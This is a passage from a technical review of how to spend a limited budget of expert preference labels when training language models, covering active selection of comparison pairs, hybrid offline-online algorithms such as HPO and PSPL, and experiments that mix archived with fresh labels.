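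The paper's claim that only a sixth of the labels are needed also applies to DPO. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reward models needed 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

DeltaQwen matters most for an expert budget because it uses no labels. In each pair, the response from a model with 32 billion parameters is assumed to be better than the one from a model with 0.6 billion. DeltaQwen had the highest DPO score. If clear contrasts are what DPO needs, a team may be able to make them without experts and save the experts for pairs whose winner it can't guess. This is less safe in specialist work, where a larger model's memo may be more fluent but wrong on the law. DeltaQwen also did worst as a reward model and lost much of its advantage under two alternatives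 to DPO.

Older results seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from one policy and used the policy's own probabilities to predict the reward gap in each pair. Labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps worked better than random selection, and labelling those with the largest gaps worked worse. But the predictions were poor. They identified the winner in about 55% of the small-gap pairs and 63% of the large-gap ones, so a small predicted gap mostly reflected the policy's uncertainty about which response was better. Sampling from a single policy also leaves fewer large differences to find.

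Selecting pairs by a rule can also fail to improve win rate. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for online DPO that picks the prompts where the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges, the rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs in win rate. It did prevent some collapses. When the smallest Gemma model trained on random pairs with a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, with large differences between runs, but it barely changed when the rule selected the pairs.

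Oh and colleagues also object that selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. The slowdown matters when a model supplies the labels, but much less when the team waits days for experts anyway. Oh and colleagues' rule has no ensemble and no separate reward model, so the result doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues' gain. It does show that a team should run random selection as a baseline before adopting anything more complicated.

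### Choosing a useful opponent

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows mathematically how a sensible-looking rule can waste comparisons. Many online methods, such as MIN-UCB, are optimistic, meaning that they favour responses that could still turn out to be the best. This works well with numerical rewards, because trying a response shows how good it is, but a preference label only shows how it compares with the other response in the pair.

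Suppose that, of three memo formats, X is better than Y and Z by 1, and Y and Z are equally good. If the first comparison is between Y and Z, an optimistic learner may conclude that both could be far better than X and almost never write X. It then keeps comparing Y with Z, which gives it no information about X. Li and Yan prove that one published method, an online form of value-incentivised preference optimisation, has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this for up to ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

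Always comparing against the starting model has the opposite problem. If its typical response is worth 0 and two new ones are worth 10 and 8, the new ones beat it 99.995% and 99.97% of the time. The expert would have to judge thousands of pairs to find out which new response is better, whereas a direct comparison between them would favour the better one 88% of the time.

Li and Yan instead pair a response from the current policy with one from the previous version, so the opponent improves along with the policy. They prove that the total loss over T rounds then grows roughly as T^0.52 when β is 0.1, without the exponential factor. The proof covers a choice among a fixed set of options with no prompts, which is a much simpler setting than a language model. But a team that collects labels in rounds could easily adopt the idea. Labels on randomly chosen prompts would also show whether the new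 version is better than the last one.

Asghari and colleagues' rule avoids both traps if the sixteen responses are varied enough. But if the policy has stopped writing format X, X won't be among the sixteen, and the rule won't request a comparison that includes it, however uncertain its value is. Adding one or two responses from an older version of the policy or another model would help.

### New labels on old responses

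An archive can supply the responses too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, start with recorded behaviour that has no labels, from simulated robot arms and mazes, and request new labels on pairs of recordings. Their method trains several reward models and uses each one to train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given point. It then asks about the pair of recordings τ1 and τ2 that maximises:

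```
| (V_i(τ1) − V_j(τ1)) − (V_i(τ2) − V_j(τ2)) |
```

V_i and V_j are two of the value functions. If V_i gives the recordings values of 10 and 4 (a gap of 6) and V_j gives them 5 and 7 (a gap of −2), the result is 8, and the functions disagree about which recording is better. If V_j instead gives them 7 and 1, the result is 0, because both gaps are 6.

With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten robot-arm tasks. A method that chooses queries on which reward models disagree averaged 30, and one that chooses queries to gain as much information as possible about the reward averaged 57. A further test changed only how queries were chosen. Across its seven tasks, the average was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries chosen by disagreement between reward models, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule.

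Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that choosing comparisons by disagreement about rewards can lead to questions about behaviour that no good policy would show. For legal memos, this suggests ignoring archived pairs in which both responses are much worse than what the current model writes, however uncertain the reward model is about them.

Ten labels won't be enough for memos. In the paper's analysis, the archive reduces the number of labels needed because it records how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions, and a text archive has no equivalent. The archive must also contain the relevant behaviour. If the current model writes in a style that the archive lacks, new labels on old responses won't cover that style.

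### Batch size, delays and rounds

At 4.7 minutes per label, each of Asghari and colleagues' batches of 64 would take five hours of expert time, or one hour with five experts working at the same time. Few teams can keep five experts available all day, and vendors usually deliver labels weekly.

The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that rate, 20,000 labels would take seven to ten weeks and 200,000 would take well over a year. A week's labels would fill about 40 of Asghari and colleagues' online batches, but only a tenth of one of their periodic rounds. Weekly collection should therefore capture some of the gain from online training, though nobody has measured how much.

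While the experts work, the team can pause training or continue it against the current reward model. If training continues, the labels will apply to an older policy's outputs when they arrive. Pausing takes longer but uses no extra expert hours, so it is usually better when expert time is the scarce resource.

Large batches can also be repetitive, because the selection rule picks every pair before any answers arrive. If the ensemble's models disagree about whether memos should include a table of risks, half the week's batch may go to that one question. Asghari and colleagues reduce this risk by taking one pair per prompt in small batches. With larger batches, the team can also require variety. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this by choosing responses so that no unlabelled response was far from a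 chosen one in the model's internal representation.

In one study, choosing comparisons for variety instead of at random added only 0.3 to 0.6 points on a test of general knowledge. Training an evaluator helped more. The evaluator was trained on about 1,700 ratings from GPT and then labelled nine times as many pairs, and the final model gained over 1 percentage point on two benchmarks. Training directly on the 1,700 ratings gained less than 0.1 points.

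There is little evidence on whether to spend more of the budget early or late. Early labels improve the policy that writes the later responses, while late labels cover responses closest to the final model's and are the only ones that can catch a fault that appears late in training. Yang, Cui and colleagues compared three ways of dividing 30,000 prompts over three rounds, after a first stage of training on existing labels. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by the simulated expert and by GPT-4.

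| Prompts per round | Simulated expert | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

They recommend using more of the budget at the start. But the two judges disagree about which plan is best, and the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so differences this small could easily be chance. The evidence for using several rounds is stronger. When the team chose the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, three rounds did better than a single round with all the prompts.

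Later results suggest that the best way to spread labelling across rounds depends on what the labels are for. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, DPO with the best selection rules got most of its gain from the first 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, while reward models improved more gradually. Equal rounds are a reasonable default, but a team that relies on a reward model has more reason to save some expert hours for the end, when the policy's responses differ most from those the team has already labelled.

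### Informative pairs that experts find hard

The ensemble can be uncertain about a pair because the labels so far don't cover it, or because experts themselves would split on it. Asking experts is very useful in the first case and much less useful in the second. In theory the ensemble learns to tell these cases apart, as it has for memos A and B in the example, where every member predicts 50%, but it needs labels to do so. If C really beats A 88% of the time, about two answers are enough on average to favour the first member over the third by 20 to 1. If experts are evenly split, about seven are needed to favour the second member over either of the others by the same margin.

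With a small budget, the rule may use many of its questions on pairs that experts can't settle. Experts are known to be less consistent when two responses are close in quality, and they may also disagree most on the topics a team cares about. The calculation of expected information should account for this. If experts guess on 40% of pairs like C against A, the expected information from an answer falls from 0.32 bits to 0.10. The easy comparison of C with D provides at least as much, and an expert could judge it faster.

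It makes sense to compare pairs by information per minute of expert time. A pair that yields 0.3 bits but takes 12 minutes gives 0.025 bits a minute, while one that yields 0.15 bits in 4 minutes gives 0.038. Yang, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every pair as requiring equal effort, and the other comparisons of selection rules here also count labels rather than expert minutes. The savings these studies report could shrink or disappear if the chosen pairs take much longer to judge.

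In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that a rater's answers are unreliable both when two items are nearly identical and when they have almost nothing in common, and they look for informative pairs between these extremes. For example, an expert can struggle to compare a one-page summary with a forty-page memo, even when the two differ greatly in quality. So the clear contrasts that helped in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment should be contrasts in quality between responses that attempt the same thing.

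Dropping every pair on which experts hesitate would be a mistake, though, because it would remove the close decisions that a strong model has to get right. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does suggest filtering out ambiguous pairs, after finding in simulations that noisier labels led to worse decisions. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) offers a compromise for ordinary classification tasks. Its method chooses uncertain items and their labellers together, based on each labeller's accuracy and available time, while limiting total expected noise. A team could likewise send its hardest pairs to the specialists who know that topic best, provided it has enough data to identify them.

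As in an audit, experts should be able to answer "no preference", so that a tie isn't recorded as a slight preference. Some of the pairs, perhaps a quarter, should be chosen at random. A selection rule picks unusual pairs, so their labels alone can't show how accurate the reward model is in general or whether the rule works better than random selection.

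## Algorithms that learn from archived and fresh labels together

A team that trains on archived and fresh labels together hopes to need fewer expert judgments than it would with either kind alone. An early formal analysis was discouraging. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, studied a task with H steps, S situations that can arise and A possible actions in each. The learner has a reference policy, such as last year's model. It can run that policy and learn from the results, explore from scratch, or combine the two. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of complete runs it needs to get within ε of the best policy is:

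```
running the reference policy only:  H³·S·C* / ε²
exploring from scratch:             H³·S·A / ε²
any method, in the worst case:      at least H³·S·min(C*, A) / ε²
```

C* is the concentrability coefficient, which is low when the reference policy covers the best policy well. The last line equals the smaller of the other two, so in the worst case no mixture improves much on the better pure strategy.

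In a case like the one the proof uses, there are 100 memo formats, and the reference policy chooses evenly among ten of them, including the best. Knowing this rules out 90 formats but doesn't show which of the ten is best. The learner still has to try all ten, and running the reference policy does that as well as any more sophisticated plan.

This result applies only partly to archives, because every run counts towards the total, including runs of the reference policy. It fits a team deciding whether its experts should rate the old model's responses or the new one's. It fits archived labels less well, because they are already paid for. The feedback is also numerical, and most of the difficulty is in learning how actions lead to new situations. That is trivial in text generation, where each new word is added to the ones before it.

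Mixing can win when the reference policy is good for only part of the task. Xie and colleagues give an algorithm, HOOVI, for a reference policy that covers the best one up to step h and may be useless afterwards. The learner follows the reference policy for h steps and explores from there. It then collects more runs of the reference policy and uses them to learn the early steps. With C now measuring coverage of those early steps, the number of runs is proportional to:

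```
H²·h·S·C + (H − h)³·S·A·C²
```

For a task with ten steps and 100 actions, this compares with exploring from scratch as follows.

| Steps the reference policy covers | C | Runs needed, relative to exploring from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 315% |

If an old model writes good memos but never ends them with a table of risks, it may make sense to let it write everything except the ending and spend the expert hours on different endings. This advantage disappears quickly when the old model handles less of the task or handles it less well.

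### Hybrid Preference Optimization

In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) count only the T fresh labels against the budget, as a team that already had an archive would. Their algorithm, HPO, also learns from preference labels rather than scores. It is unrelated to HyPO, which uses no fresh labels. The policy and a second "sampling" policy both begin as copies of the starting model. Round t then goes as follows.

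1. Draw a prompt. The current policy writes one response and the sampling policy writes another.
2. An expert compares them, and the label joins the other fresh labels.
3. Draw γ pairs at random from the archive. The same pair can come up more than once.
4. Have the sampling policy write t + γ further responses, which nobody labels.
5. Train the policy on all the fresh labels, the γ archived pairs and the unlabelled responses.
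6. Update the sampling policy, for example to a random choice among all the versions so far.

In step 5, training minimises this loss:

```
α·Σ log π(y)  −  Σ log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )
```

The sum on the right is the ordinary DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred response in each labelled pair and y⁻ is the rejected one. It treats archived and fresh pairs identically. The sum on the left runs over the unlabelled responses. Minimising it makes the sampling policy's usual responses less likely, which pushes the new policy towards different responses, and α sets how strongly.

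The archive's influence depends on γ. If γ is 500, archived pairs make up 83% of the labelled data in round 100 and 33% in round 1,000. If γ is 0, HPO becomes XPO, an existing online method.

After the last round, HPO returns whichever of its T policies scores highest on the true objective. A simulation can calculate that score, but a team would need a test set and more expert judgments to estimate it. Choosing one of the T policies at random would avoid this extra evaluation, and the proof seems to allow it, since it concerns the average over all rounds.

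### Counting the directions an archive has explored

HPO has a general guarantee that doesn't require rewards to take any particular form. The comparison with offline and online learning uses a special case, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of d features. Two memos that differ only in their citations can teach a model about the weight on citations and nothing else. Bose and colleagues therefore look at the differences in features within each archived pair. They measure how much these differences vary along each of d perpendicular directions, using the eigenvalues of the matrix of average squared differences. A direction counts as unexplored if its eigenvalue is below a threshold proportional to 1/T, and d_hyb is the number of unexplored directions. The limits on the final policy's error are then:

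```
offline, n archived labels:      at least √(d²/n) in the worst case
online, T fresh labels:          at least √(d²/T) in the worst case
HPO, archive + T fresh labels:   at most  √(d·d_hyb/T)
```

All three leave out constants and logarithms. The two lower limits come from a reduction. If two responses each receive a numerical score with noise from a Gumbel distribution, and only the higher-scoring response is recorded, the results follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Any method that learns from comparisons can therefore learn from scores, using two scores for each comparison, so the known limits on learning from scores also apply to comparisons.

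Suppose d is 100 and the archive leaves ten directions unexplored. The numerator is 10,000 for online learning and 1,000 for HPO, so HPO reaches the same error with about a tenth of the fresh labels. If online learning needed 5,000 fresh labels, which would take about 390 expert hours at 4.7 minutes per label, HPO would need 500 and about 39 hours.

The archive doesn't have to contain good responses. A thousand mediocre memos with different numbers of citations still cover the citation direction, even though C* is infinite if the best memo is missing. This condition is more realistic for an archive from an older model than requiring that the model already wrote the best response.

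This advantage does not contradict the negative result in *Policy Finetuning*. The archive does not count against the budget here, and in the worst case it provides no exploration, so d_hyb equals d and the advantage disappears.

### Whether a tenth of the labels is enough

The intuition is sound, since an archive that fixed 90 of 100 weights exactly would leave only ten to learn. But the theorem requires an archive to do much less than that.

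The definition of d_hyb does not depend on how many labels the archive holds. If an archive has only 90 labels, one for each of 90 directions, each eigenvalue is around 1/90. This is well above 1/T for 1,000 fresh labels, so all 90 directions count as explored. Yet a single label is wrong, favoring the worse response, 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1. HPO draws the same 90 labels repeatedly, which repeats their errors instead of averaging them out, but the analysis counts every draw as new evidence.

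A more sensible standard is to have about as many archived labels for each explored direction as fresh labels for each unexplored one. If 1,000 fresh labels are split evenly among ten unexplored directions, each gets 100, so 90 explored directions would need about 9,000 archived labels in total.

The phrase "up to constants and logarithms" also hides substantial terms. In the proof, each direction adds log(1 + 4T/(γλ)) to the exploration still needed, where λ is the direction's eigenvalue plus a small constant. The total, multiplied by 1 + γ/T, determines how many fresh labels the guarantee requires. Bose and colleagues drop the explored directions from the total as negligible, but they are not negligible in the example. With T and γ both at 10,000 and the constant as small as 1/γ, each explored direction adds at least 4.5 on average and each unexplored one adds 10.6. The total is about 510,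 which the factor of 1 + γ/T doubles to 1,020, compared with 1,060 without an archive.

With these numbers, the guarantee requires 97% of the fresh labels that online learning would need. Reducing γ to 2,000 lowers that to 74%. These are upper limits, so HPO may need fewer in practice, but the proof doesn't establish a tenfold saving.

The error limit for HPO has a further factor of R·exp(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor greatly increases the number of labels needed, which grows with the square of the error's constant.

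| Reward range R | How often the best response beats the worst | Multiplier on the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 55 |
| 2 | 88% | 12,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5 million |

The claim that HPO beats the lower bound for online learning leaves out this multiplier, which is large enough to offset a tenfold advantage even when R is 1. Comparing HPO's guarantee with XPO's is fairer, because the multiplier appears in both and cancels.

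The most doubtful assumption for an old archive is that archived and fresh labels follow the same Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the old raters chose the longer of two otherwise equal memos 60% of the time, and current experts choose it 40% of the time. The theorem sets γ in proportion to T. If γ equals T, and such pairs are equally common in both sets, the longer memo is chosen 50% of the time in the combined data, even in the last round. Doubling the number of fresh labels also doubles γ, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the error. HPO has no step that compares the two sets to reveal the problem.

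A team that suspects a preference shift could instead set γ to the archive's effective number of labels, which is at most 100 for a typical shift of 5 percentage points. With γ at 100 and 1,000 fresh labels, the combined preference for length would be 42%, close to the current experts' 40%. Nobody has tested HPO with γ chosen this way, but the reasoning is the same as for weighting two averages by how much information each contains.

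The paper's experiment can't settle any of these doubts, because one fixed reward function generates all the labels. Each prompt is a pair of random numbers, there are 500 possible responses, and the reward is a weighted sum of 100 features. The archive holds 500 pairs of responses from the starting model. Bose and colleagues set γ to 500 and compared HPO with online and offline versions of DPO and of value-incentivised preference optimisation. Offline training on the 500 pairs gave poor policies, but HPO, which used the same pairs and some fresh labels, did better than every alternative with the same total number of labels. The comparison is strict because the online methods got fresh labels in place of HPO's archived ones. The result shows that an archive too weak to train on alone can still be useful, at least when it is free of bias.

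### Treating the archive as a prior

Agnihotri and colleagues use their model of rater competence in Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), an algorithm they published at AISTATS in 2026. PSPL maintains a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The archive determines the initial distribution, and each fresh label narrows it. Only the quality of the final policy counts, so PSPL can request labels for poor responses if that helps it learn.

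1. Start with a broad distribution over the feature weights θ, and another over how the environment responds to actions.
2. Update both using the archive. The result is the prior for the fresh labels.
3. Draw two complete sets of parameters at random from the current distributions.
4. Compute the best policy for each set, and have each policy produce one response.
5. An expert compares the two responses. Update the distributions and return to step 3.
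6. When the budget runs out, return the best policy for the most probable parameters.

Both draws give the same answer to questions the archive has settled but often differ on the rest, and the responses follow the same pattern. Suppose archived labels show clearly that experts like citations but contain nothing about tables of risks. Both memos will then have citations, and often only one will have a table. PSPL therefore collects feedback on tables without anyone having to define an unexplored direction.

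The exact distributions are too hard to calculate, so the practical version approximates each draw. It fits the parameters to a random subset of the data, keeping each fresh label with probability 75% and each archived one with probability 60%, and adds random noise to the prior. It does this twice, with different random choices, to get the two draws.

The rater's competence, λ, determines how far the archive narrows the distribution, because the labels are evidence only about the rater's own weights, ϑ, and λ sets how close the true weights are likely to be to ϑ. In the version that allows several raters, a team could treat the old and current panels as two raters. It would give the current panel a very high λ, because the current standard is the target. The old panel's 1/λ would then be the typical size of the shift in each weight.

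This again limits how much the archive can help. Suppose the weight on citations is uncertain, and the memos in each pair differ by one unit of citations. An archive of any size can add at most λ² to the precision (one divided by the variance) of PSPL's estimate of the current weight. A fresh label adds at most 0.25, so when choices are close to even, the archive is worth at most about 4λ² fresh labels.

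| Old panel's λ | Typical shift in the weight | Upper limit on the archive's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 fresh labels |
| 5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 10,000 |

Shifting the weight by 0.2 changes a 50% choice probability by 5 percentage points, and the limit of 100 is the same as for a single win rate. Unlike HPO with γ equal to T, this version of PSPL relies less on the archive as fresh labels accumulate.

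### A guarantee that proves too much

For N archived labels and K fresh ones, the guarantee in the paper is, without constants and logarithms:

```
loss of final policy ≤ √( δ·S²·A·H³ / K )
δ = 2·exp(−N(1 + e)²) + exp(−N(1 − e)³/4)
```

Here e is an upper limit on how often the rater prefers the worse response. If e is 30%, 100 archived labels multiply the limit on the loss by 0.014, and 1,000 archived labels make it practically zero after a few fresh labels.

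This can't be true of every archive. A learner can't learn anything about memo style C from ten thousand comparisons of styles A and B if C has features of its own, yet the formula would give a near-perfect guarantee. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that e accounts for poor coverage, but their formula for e depends on the archived responses only through Δ, the smallest reward gap in any archived pair, and not on which responses are missing.

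Another problem is that the formula for e, as printed, gives a less knowledgeable rater a lower error rate, whereas the steps of the proof lead to the opposite sign. With the sign corrected, the guarantee is harder to satisfy, because the rater's mistakes about the weights must be small compared with Δ. A single near-tie in the archive makes Δ almost zero and e at least 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous, and any large archive will contain near-ties. So a team can't use this bound to divide a budget, and the case for PSPL rests on its experiments.

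### The experiments, and misjudged competence

Most of the tests use two small simulated tasks, swimming up a river against the current and driving an underpowered car up a hill. With 1,000 archived comparisons, PSPL ended with better policies than two earlier methods, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) and LPbRL. DPS also used the archive, but LPbRL had no access to it, so the gap between PSPL and LPbRL is hard to interpret. PSPL's results improved as the archive grew, even when the rater was mediocre (β = 5).

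The largest test fine-tuned an image generator using 50,000 archived preferences from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. Over five runs, PSPL's final images scored higher than those from DPS, though PSPL took about 6% longer to train. People supplied the archived labels, but a combination of two automated scorers supplied the fresh ones, so the two sources may well have had different standards, and the experiment doesn't measure that difference. The same scorers also judged the final images. Training used 100,000 fresh comparisons for each group of similar prompts. At 4.7 minutes per comparison, experts would need about 7,800 hours to label one group.

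PSPL needs values for β and λ, and a team may get them wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues tested three kinds of error on the simulated tasks:

- a rater who always picks the response they consider better, where PSPL expects some randomness
- a wrong value of β, when the true value was 10
- a wrong value of λ, when the true value was 1,000

PSPL did worse as β and λ moved further from their true values, but still did better than the earlier methods in all three tests. The paper concludes that knowing λ exactly isn't necessary.

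That conclusion is too optimistic for an old archive. A rater with λ = 1,000 knows the true weights almost perfectly, so setting λ too low wastes good labels and setting it too high makes almost no difference. Setting λ too high is dangerous when the rater's view is wrong. Suppose the old panel's weight on citations is 1, the current experts' weight is 0.2, and the team sets λ to 10. From the archive alone, PSPL would estimate the current weight at about 1, give or take 0.1. Both of its draws would then favour heavy citation, so few comparisons would test whether experts still want it. Matching the archive's influence would also take about 400 fresh labels on citations, compared with four if λ were 1.

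The archive can't supply the right value of λ either. β can be estimated from the labels, by maximum likelihood or from how evenly the archived choices are spread, but the paper points out that λ can't, because one archive from one rater contains only a single draw of ϑ. An audit gives a rough estimate of λ, because current experts' labels on the same pairs show how far the two panels' weights differ. The audit's uncertainty is a reason to choose a low λ. If that is overcautious, the team has bought some fresh labels it didn't need, which is less harmful than training on an outdated standard.

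### The forerunner with numerical scores

The same four researchers had already used an archive of preferences as a prior, with the same model of rater competence, in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduced warmPref-PS, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* also presents. The algorithm learns from archived comparisons, but its fresh feedback consists of numerical scores. Each round it draws one set of weights, picks the best option under them and observes a score for that option. The scores are meant to come from a reward model, or from a single user whose tastes differ from those of the general population that labelled the archive.

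In tests with ten options and four features, just five archived comparisons from a mediocre rater cut total regret by 25% to 50%. The default archive had 20 comparisons, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The reductions are large partly because the problem is small and 100 rounds leave little time to recover from a slow start.

Its guarantee handles coverage better than PSPL's because the analysis keeps in contention every option that either won at least one archived comparison or never appeared in one. The bound on regret includes the term (1 − μ)^(2N), where N is the number of archived comparisons and μ is the probability that the rarest option fills a given position in an archived pair. With 20 comparisons, this term is 1.5% if μ is 10%, and 67% if μ is 1%.

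If experts give scores instead of comparisons, warmPref-PS would treat differences in strictness between experts as differences between the memos. The algorithm suits a team with one current expert, or a team whose reward model is already accurate on new responses.

### Inputs, assumptions and tests compared

| | HOOVI | HPO | warmPref-PS | PSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old material | A policy to run again | Preference labels | Preference labels | Preference labels |
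| Fresh feedback | Numerical rewards | Preference labels | Numerical scores | Preference labels |
| Settings to choose | The last step the old policy covers | γ, α and β | The old rater's β and λ | Each rater's β and λ |
| Assumption about standards | One reward function | One Bradley-Terry model | Old rater's weights scattered around the true ones | Each rater's weights scattered around the true ones |
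| Guarantee | Fewer runs when the uncovered part is short | Error falls with d_hyb, but the proof has gaps | Constant regret with a very large archive from a near-perfect rater | Loss falls exponentially with archive size, but coverage is missing |
| Largest test | None | 500 responses, 500 archived pairs | Ten options | Image generator, 50,000 archived pairs |

None of these papers trains a language model. HPO would be the easiest to add to an existing DPO pipeline, because it only changes which pairs go into training and adds one term to the loss. PSPL handles a change of panel better, but it computes two new policies for every comparison, which for a language model could mean two training runs per label. A team that receives labels weekly could instead train one pair of policies each week and use it for all of that week's comparisons. This would reduce training to two runs a week, but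 some labels would be redundant because they would all compare the same two policies.

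## Experiments that mixed old and new data

An archived label records an earlier rater's judgment of responses from an earlier model, and one can be much more out of date than the other. If a team updates its model every month but keeps the same experts and instructions, the responses are old but the team can still trust the judgments. Rewriting the instructions makes the judgments out of date, even for last week's responses.

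| | Old judgments | New judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses | The archive as it stands | Archived pairs that current experts rate again |
| New responses | None, because the old raters never saw them | Fresh labels |

Researchers have trained language models on many mixtures of old and new data, usually with much simpler methods than HPO or PSPL. In most of these experiments, one automated judge labelled everything, so even the old responses had new labels. The results show how useful old responses are when their labels are still correct.

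### Keeping, sampling or discarding earlier rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated a team that collects labels in rounds. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions from the public AlpacaFarm dataset twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then trained a new policy against it, starting again from the original model. They compared three ways to handle the earlier labels and ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

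| Earlier labels | Training data in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1,000 labels, all from round four | Much better than a single round |
| Sample | 1,000 labels, spread over all four rounds | Slightly better than discarding |
| Keep all | 4,000 labels | Best |

After a single round, heavy training against the reward model pushed the true score below zero, a severe case of overoptimisation. All three methods avoided this by round four. Keeping all the data had its clearest advantage at KL divergences of 50 to 200 from the starting model. The gains from each round shrank after the third.

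The obvious reason is that the reward model that kept everything had four times as many labels. The older labels probably also helped by covering a wider range of responses. Each policy restarted from the original model, so its early responses in every round resembled those from round one. A reward model trained only on the latest responses could score those early responses incorrectly.

The comparison between discarding and sampling is fairer, because both used 1,000 labels. Replacing about three-quarters of the newest labels with older ones did no harm. If that held for real experts, a team could collect 250 labels in the fourth round instead of 1,000 and save about 59 hours, at 4.7 minutes per label. But such a team would keep all 3,000 older labels and add the 250, which Wolf and colleagues did not test. They also didn't train on 4,000 labels of the newest policy's responses, which would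 have separated the effect of volume from the effect of variety.

A team that had to delete its old labels may still have the reward models it trained on them. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of the reward models from all four rounds worked no better than using the newest one alone. With 160 million parameters each, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as keeping all the labels.

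New labels did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. These models are tiny by current standards, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger ones, but restarting is cheap compared with expert time.

### Mixing in other models' responses

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used larger models and a different kind of old data. They used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The second had previously been trained only to imitate examples. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 prompts with answers from several models, including GPT-4. The on-policy responses came from the starting model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred responses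 in both sets.

For the Llama model, on-policy data worked better on tasks where answers are objectively right or wrong. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.7 points higher with on-policy than with off-policy data on maths prompts, and 7.0 points higher on coding. On open-ended tasks it was lower with on-policy data, by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Even in a category with 200 of the benchmark's 805 prompts, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the open-ended differences could easily be chance, and the maths and coding differences aren't certain either. Tang and colleagues' earlier comparison gives this pattern some support, because their gap between online and offline training was smallest on general chat.

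If the pattern is real, a team may find its old responses most useful on open-ended topics, where its old judgments are least reliable because experts' tastes differ and instructions change. That would favour relabelling archived pairs on those topics and buying new pairs for questions with right answers. The experiment could not show the effects of differing tastes or changing instructions because it used one automated judge with one standard.

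Li and Khashabi then took half the training pairs from each source. They repeated the test on HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, and gave every method the same number of pairs. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training pairs | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
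| Off-policy | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture scored highest in every column, and an even split did better than the other ratios tested. The mixture also beat HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on unlabelled samples to DPO. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 6.03 points over the two pure datasets, but that figure matches the Tulu columns alone. The average gain for Llama is 3.0 points. Since Tulu started out weaker, a team with a well-trained model should expect a gain closer to Llama's.

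Variety alone doesn't explain the result. Sampling the starting model at higher temperatures, which makes its responses more random, lowered the Llama score from 26.9 to 26.2, and prompting it for different answers lowered the score to 21.4. The extra responses were more varied but also worse.

Filtering the off-policy pairs helped further. Li and Khashabi kept the 40% with the highest total reward and mixed them with an equal number of on-policy pairs. When they trained on filtered pairs alone, selecting pairs for quality worked better than selecting pairs the starting model was likely to write, at every size they tried except the largest. A team could filter an archive this way without using expert time, provided its reward model is accurate on the archive.

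Calling this data "old" is somewhat misleading, because UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, some of them much stronger than the model in training. An archive of responses from a team's own earlier, weaker model offers less, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that weak preferred responses would limit the gain.

### Mixing within a pair or a response

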